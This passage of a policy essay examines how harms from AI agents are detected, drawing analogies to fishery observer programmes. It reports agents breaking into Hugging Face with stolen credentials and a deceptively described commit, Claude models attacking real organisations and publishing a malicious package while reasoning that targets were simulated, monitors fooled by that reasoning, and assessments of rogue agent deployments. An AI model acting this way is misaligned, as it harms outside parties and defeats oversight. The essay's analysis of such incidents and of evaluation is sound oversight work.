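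The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and no person could have read them all in six days. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The model made mistakes that the investigators caught only later, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

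About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but they are not confident that they would have detected any. A fishery would have a similar problem if it sent a crew member from the same fleet to check the observer's count. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least part of the work, because models with different training are less likely to make the same mistakes or excuses.

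Critics objected that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and that the investigation excluded the most worrying question, how agents came to control parts of OpenAI's own network. Some refused to call the work independent because OpenAI set the scope, could edit the result and would decide whether to invite anyone back. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they realised the agents had begun to cooperate before the period they could study.

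The investigators reply that OpenAI answered their questions openly and twice gave them more data when they asked, and that they took no payment apart from the free credits. They concede that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their decisions when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, which omits the number of agents involved and the fact that some of the July transcripts were false. The investigation was worth doing, but the critics are right about its independence. The captain of a tuna seiner can't choose which days the observer may watch or edit the report. OpenAI could do both, and the investigators' concession shows that a company can influence what outsiders write without asking them to change a finding.

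### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for twelve weeks or more.

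In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

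Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

PyPI's automatic security checks caught the malicious package and removed it within about an hour. They treated it as ordinary malware, and PyPI's staff learned that it came from an AI agent only when Anthropic told them. A public database of reports from affected parties would miss such cases, because those parties would not know that an AI agent was responsible.

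Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests for AI developers, had created the environments for all these tests. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Involving an outsider evidently does little to help detect harm unless the outsider's job is to look for it.

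The harmful runs were also very rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If somebody had read a random 5 per cent of the transcripts, the chance of coming across at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 0.05)^6 ≈ 26%

The chance of finding any given single-run incident would have been 5 per cent. A random sample is a good way to estimate how often a common harm occurs, but to find a few serious incidents a developer has to search every run.

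### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic reported in September that its full, AI-led search had missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, at least six months before the discovery. The need to give METR a complete set of records had exposed the gap before METR read any of them.

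Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes a large undiscovered break-in less likely, though Claude's review could have missed some, as the earlier search did. The scan targeted break-ins over the internet, so it would not find harm that an agent did inside a system it was allowed to use.

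Searching the records did not settle what they meant. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as operational mistakes, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

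The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run without its surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated plainly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of the replays.

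Claude's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the run. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they relied on its reasoning that the targets were simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning in this way provides no independent check, like a fishery observer who copies the tuna catch from the captain. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

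METR's investigation of the four incidents will have fewer restrictions than the one at OpenAI. It is scheduled to last eight weeks at first. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

### Why the victim noticed in one case and the developer in the other

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had missed. Anthropic found its own first three incidents, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. The difference is probably due in part to the size of the attacks. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face at once and ran commands on 41 of its server processes. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved single copies of Claude working alone, mostly using simple techniques against weak passwords and unprotected pages. Such attacks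 produce fewer signals, and organisations with weak passwords may not have anyone watching for them.

Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped. It employs security staff, uses AI to sort its alerts and could run a large model on its own machines to analyse the attack. Most affected parties are more like Tom, who has no logs, or the volunteers who maintain free software. Detection by affected parties therefore works best for large attacks on capable organisations, and developers have to find most of the rest by searching their own records.

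A search of transcripts can cover every run, including those whose victims would never notice, but it depends on somebody deciding to look. Anthropic held the transcripts from April for at least twelve weeks and found the incidents within about a day of starting to search. It started because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so anyone monitoring it live would have had time to intervene.

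The organisation that runs a test may also be neither the developer nor the victim. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Because the institute ran the test, it could find the problem without waiting for Anthropic or a victim to report it.

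## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to an AI company's systems and staff as an employee. This role is the closest counterpart in AI to that of an observer aboard a fishing vessel. METR's six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face were an early example. Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing just before release also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents, or how staff respond to alerts. OpenAI had failures in both monitoring coverage and responses to alerts in June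 and July.

### From a three-week trial to a public promise

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own agents and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. Keeping the details secret makes sense because a list of ways to evade a monitor would help an attacker, but it also prevented most potential reviewers from checking the work.

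METR ran a wider exercise at about the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

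Each participating company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, and could remove or disguise anything non-public about itself. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

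The right to withdraw silently is the most serious of these weaknesses. A company with embarrassing results could have left without readers ever knowing that it had taken part. The voluntary part of the observer programme on small tuna seiners has a similar problem, because the vessels that accept an observer may differ from those that refuse.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

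Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than what Altman promised, since a company could meet it by hiring one auditor for one narrow question. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of the pledge.

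### The arrangements now running

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work under the new access. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, one of the four, is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator examines | Length and staff |
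|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Ongoing, six people |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control in training, tests or internal use | Four months, six people |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), then its monitors | Two assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
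| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | A pilot |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

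The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else, and it approves the individual staff members.

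Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals. An observer on a tuna vessel has stronger protection against refusals, because the treaty lists what the captain must let the observer see.

METR has more freedom in its first assessment at OpenAI, but the assessment covers only the largest training run. METR can set its own priorities, run its own experiments, and examine saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but finding no problems there wouldn't show that the other runs had none, just as a manager learns little about the rest of a fleet from a careful crew on its largest vessel.

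Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the fixed-length OpenAI pilots. The team will ask whether training rewards models for undermining control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. The third question is closest to a fishery observer's work because it concerns what agents have actually done.

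Conversations with employees are the most contentious part of Apollo's terms. Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

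Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

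Von Arx's complaint is serious because people often know things that the data doesn't show. Tips helped the eastern Pacific's tuna commission identify unreliable observers. At OpenAI in June and July, nobody had put together what different employees had seen. Someone reading the staff's messages would have been more likely to do so than someone reading a selected set of tests.

METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI take no payment from the companies they evaluate, though both use computing that those companies provide for free. Goodfire's case is less clear. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well be useful, but an evaluator who helps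 debug a training run is more like an engineer on the vessel than an observer.

### What a company may remove

METR finished its first long assessment at Anthropic in the autumn, so there is now some evidence of how the publication rules work in practice. It assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

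METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. But the report discloses at the start that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

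Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, a reasonable concern that even someone who cares only about safety might share. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

They still can't check the conclusion. The main published measurement is a combined score on many tests, which METR estimates has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR had other evidence, but acknowledges that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

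Even so, the access revealed something that nobody outside could have found. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could compare this with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

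The public statement was not false, but it favoured the company, much as a logbook entry can be rounded in the vessel's favour. METR found the discrepancy by comparing two records of the same thing, as fisheries scientists do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

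A company's formal rights over an evaluator's report have been a poor guide to how much it removes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. The table compares METR's reports.

| METR's report | The company's rights | What the company removed |
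|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies | Each could remove its own non-public information or withdraw, but not veto the final report | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| October review at Anthropic | Could veto publication or remove any part | Nothing |
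| November assessment at Anthropic | Could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | A majority of the most informative evidence |

This is probably because the October reviewers had seen little that Anthropic needed to hide. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, while the November team saw data on computing and on how staff use AI. A report based on limited access contains little to redact, so a report without redactions is not necessarily more independent.

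The terms that Anthropic announced in October are better than either of these. The company cannot veto METR's findings, and it can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, though it decides whether information belongs in a category. METR's autumn assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain why it ran under broader terms. The new terms might not have changed the result much. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and a category for such information would cover a lot of the evidence about research speed.

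Having someone other than the company settle disputes would probably help more. Transluce's agreement partly provides for this. Transluce can take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation. In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the member countries jointly settle disputes over an observer's data.

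Some other terms at OpenAI also restrict what the public will learn. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's general principles, which also give a company time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a count of harm that has already happened.

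### The terms that outsiders recommend

Charnock and colleagues break the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table gives their options and recommendations.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, alignment of models | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
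| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after an event, unannounced | Continuous work, plus an investigation after a serious incident |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
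| Who hears serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

Continuous presence may be the most valuable of these recommendations. A company that knows when an assessment begins and ends can behave better while it lasts, as tuna captains did when the observer's notes could lead to prosecution. An evaluator who is always there still influences the staff, but the influence is the same every day. Under Amodei's commitment, METR's work at Anthropic would be continuous. Charnock's team accepts periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim measure where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, and OpenAI's pilots are closer to these reviews.

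The team would give companies only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A company that refuses a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. The team also acknowledges drawbacks. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets by accident, companies may fear lawsuits over what an assessment uncovers, and helping evaluators takes staff away from other work.

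The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for evaluators whom the company does not own or govern, who have no other significant business with it, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. It also calls for each company to host several evaluator organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to report their methods, access and findings, and speak directly to the company's board. The company must not retaliate over unflattering results, which should not put the evaluators' funding at risk. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

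OpenAI meets the request for several organisations but not the request for access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to meeting the second. The letter would not have prevented the November redactions, because it lets companies protect critical intellectual property interests. Nobody has yet proposed a convincing way for the public to check a conclusion when the evidence is a trade secret.

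### The case against, and the replies

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, first because METR lacks independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not legally audit it. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

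The best evidence that METR is not just trying to please its host is its published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised a staff survey that the argument relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

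The published criticism does not answer the objection, because social pressure would mostly affect what an evaluator leaves out. METR admitted leaving unflattering claims out of the report on four companies, which is evidence of this effect even if the claims were minor. The ties seem to have made METR gentler but not dishonest. That is a good reason to have several evaluators with different social ties.

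The second objection is that there are too few evaluators. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands and has millions of users. But the effort has grown quickly. The March trial took three person-weeks, and the investigation at OpenAI took at most 18 person-days. The autumn assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo's pilot could reach 100 person-weeks if all six people work full time.

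Whether this is enough depends on how rare the harm is. Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July involved real break-ins. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six by reading runs at random, evaluators would need to read a share c such that

1 − (1 − c)^6 = 0.95, so c ≈ 39%

That is about 55,000 transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about five years, and ten minutes is optimistic for runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A small team looking for rare harms therefore has to rely on software to read the transcripts, and can use its own time to test how much the software misses.

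Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, so METR has an incentive not to offend. This is correct, and it is the biggest difference from the tuna fishery, where a large vessel cannot legally leave to fish without an observer. The public promises offer a little protection, because expelling an evaluator would now attract attention, whereas a silent withdrawal in March would not have. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Mowshowitz's more modest answer for OpenAI is that nobody was forcing the company to do this, the evaluators are credible, and the work is worth having even though it falls short of the promise.

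Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection, stated in its title. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar case in October. She said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that results are hard to compare if everyone uses different methods. She added that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

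Two trained fishery observers counted very different numbers of sharks on the same trips, so even a standard method doesn't ensure consistent counts. OpenAI has four evaluators on site and could run a similar test by giving two of them the same transcripts and comparing their findings. Until someone does this, it will be hard to tell whether two evaluators who disagree have seen different behaviour or counted the same behaviour differently.

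### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

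The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the complaint was about the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. The public statements don't settle whether that happened here. Whoever is right, employees will say less if they believe they could lose their jobs over an ill-judged conversation with METR, and the evaluators will not know what they have missed.

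OpenAI's November terms remove some of the uncertainty, because employees on the approved list know they are allowed to talk. The terms may make matters worse for anyone else, because a worried employee who contacts Apollo privately will learn that Apollo has to involve the company before the two can talk properly. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

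### Harm outside the company

Embedded evaluators mostly look at how a company trains its models and how its own staff use them. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", and the four it announced fit that description. METR's autumn work at Anthropic concerned the company's research and its written arguments about risk. Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on internal use, though they want later assessments to go further.

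It makes sense to start inside AI companies because they use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer restrictions, and outsiders otherwise can't see this use. But the deleted databases and lost rental bookings were in other people's systems, and the volunteers who spend hours on bad code also work outside these companies.

Some of the agreements and proposals go a little further. METR's investigations of the break-ins at Hugging Face and by Anthropic's models concern real harm to outside organisations. But in both cases the agents were in the developer's own tests or under its control, and the developer had already acknowledged the incidents. Such investigations can explain a known harm in depth, but they can't be used to estimate how many other harms have gone unnoticed.

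Transluce will publish only about released models, so its findings will concern models that customers use. But its evidence will come from OpenAI's tests, not from customers' sessions. A finding that a model often conceals its mistakes in tests would be a useful warning but not a count of the harm, much as inspecting a vessel's net in port can reveal a fault that would drown dolphins but not how many have drowned.

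OpenAI's September principles come closer. Under them, assessors would examine the company's safety arguments for "external deployment" as well as for training and internal use, and would test how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions. The November pilots have not included the first of these tasks. Amodei's commitment also gives evaluators the job of reporting incidents, and he did not limit this to incidents inside Anthropic. If METR interpreted the job broadly, it could ask to see customers' complaints and Anthropic's records of harm after release.

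The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to assess "any significant incidents of real-world harm", but its condition on access exempts the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. The exemption is reasonable, because Priya's employer never agreed to let METR read its files. It also means that an evaluator with all the access the Forum asks for might learn that Priya's agent deleted a folder without learning that the folder held Tom's only recordings.

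Embedded evaluators could measure side effects well in the company's own offices, where thousands of employees use agents every day. The company holds the transcripts and its file-system records, and an evaluator could ask the person whose work had disappeared what was in it. No current programme for deployed agents combines all these sources.

The resulting rate of harm would still be a poor estimate for customers. An AI company's employees know the agents' weaknesses, keep better backups than most people and often use models that nobody else has. Applying their rate to a car rental firm or a school would repeat the mistake of estimating a whole fleet's thresher shark catch from Ecuadorian vessels. To estimate the customers' rate, an evaluator would need records from the customers' own systems, and the developer does not have most of those records to share.

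## An observer programme for deployed agents, worked through

Embedded evaluators see little of what agents do in customers' systems, so counting side effects there would take a separate programme. Researchers have proposed some of its parts, and recent laws provide a few others.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The essay *Visibility into AI Agents* summarises a 2024 paper by Chan and eleven co-authors that describes three measures. An agent identifier shows other people and programs that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a line of text attached to each request the agent sends, linked to a card that lists the developer, the user and the agent's tools. Real-time monitoring checks actions as the agent takes them and can hold one back until the user approves it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Activity logs record the agent's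 actions for later investigation.

Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool, because software has to decide at once whether to intervene. Priya's agent broke no such rule when it deleted an old folder. A log would include the deletion, but several companies may each hold part of the record. Chan's paper suggests that logs kept by the company behind a tool may reveal more about the tool's effects than those kept by the company running the agent. This was true of Railway in the PocketOS case.

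Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring is not yet mature. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. Recording every step would cost too much, and even a bank willing to pay would find the data spread across companies that do not share it. Meanwhile, tools that let agents act, for instance by editing files or moving money, grew from 27 per cent of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

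There is also little agreement on what to record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, the American standards agency. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and few incentives to report incidents. Some also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which in a fishery would miss dolphin deaths that never made the news.

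### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering ordinary side effects. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Losing a company's database might count as serious harm to property, but losing Tom's recordings probably would not.

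The duty to report such incidents to national authorities applies only to providers of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is meant for one of eight areas, such as education or the courts, so a general coding agent may not qualify. Draft guidelines from May would widen this to include any general-purpose system whose provider had not clearly excluded high-risk uses (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

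Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, according to the clause quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty could cover agents that are not high-risk. But a developer can report only what it knows about, and Anthropic would have had no record of the renters affected by the PocketOS deletion.

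The AI Office also has sole authority over systems whose provider built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That seems to include Claude Code but not Cursor when it runs Anthropic's model. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* reports that any person or organisation can complain to the office about an alleged breach of the act that falls under its sole authority. To use this channel, Tom would have to argue that somebody had broken the act, not just report a loss.

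Gardhouse and colleagues find another gap on the customer's side. The act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, but does not clearly require the deployer to put those oversight measures into practice. Companies that supply the tools agents use, presumably including Railway, mostly fall outside the act's categories.

American state laws set a much higher threshold for harm. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's version of the bill, defines harm from a "catastrophic risk" as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report a loss of control or a theft of the model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer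 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deleted databases fall far below this threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only as deception.

Members of the public can also report incidents, under the same definition. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, so no deadline applies to a harm that nobody notices.

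From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor each year, which California and New York do not require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's safety rules but does not have to count harms in customers' systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both already law, also require incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised, so all three probably have the same gap for smaller harms.

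### Choosing what to watch

An observer programme would look for harms that nobody has reported. It would spend most of its effort on single sessions, each running from a user's request to the agent's closing report, because there are many of them and each takes fairly little work to check. It would also follow a few deployers' whole systems for a week at a time, which could reveal a program that an agent left running, or two agents that keep undoing each other's work.

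A week of observing one deployer provides less information than the number of sessions suggests. If the deployer's agents run 5,000 sessions with the same settings and the same faulty backup, those sessions are closer to one observation than to 5,000. Similarly, a group of silky sharks caught in one set is closer to one event than to a separate event for each shark.

The programme needs a complete list of sessions to choose from. Anthropic can't provide one for its customers' agents, because it has no reliable way to link their separate calls into sessions. Instead, the software that runs an agent could give each session a number and register it with the programme, without any of the session's content. Once sessions had ended, the programme would select one in a thousand at random, so nobody could know in advance which ones it would check.

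People who run agents on their own hardware might not register them. Chan suggests that providers of outside tools could require proof of an identifier before giving an agent access. Railway, for example, could refuse a delete command from an unregistered agent. This requirement would leave fewer sessions off the list, but Chan warns that it could lock people into approved agents that do not serve them well.

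### Comparing the system before and after

Since the programme selects sessions only after they end, it needs a record of the system from before every session. Copying everything would be far too expensive, so the deployer's software could list each file's owner, size, date of last use and fingerprint (a short code calculated from the file's contents). It would also list scheduled tasks and who has permission to do what. The software would make a second list when the session ended. For selected sessions, it would make a third list a month later. For the rest, it would delete the lists after a few days.

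In Priya's case, the comparison would show that a folder of audio files belonging to Tom disappeared during the session, and that no file with the same fingerprints remained on the drive or in the backup. The agent's log records neither fact. An observer would still need to ask Tom whether he had another copy at home and whether the loss mattered.

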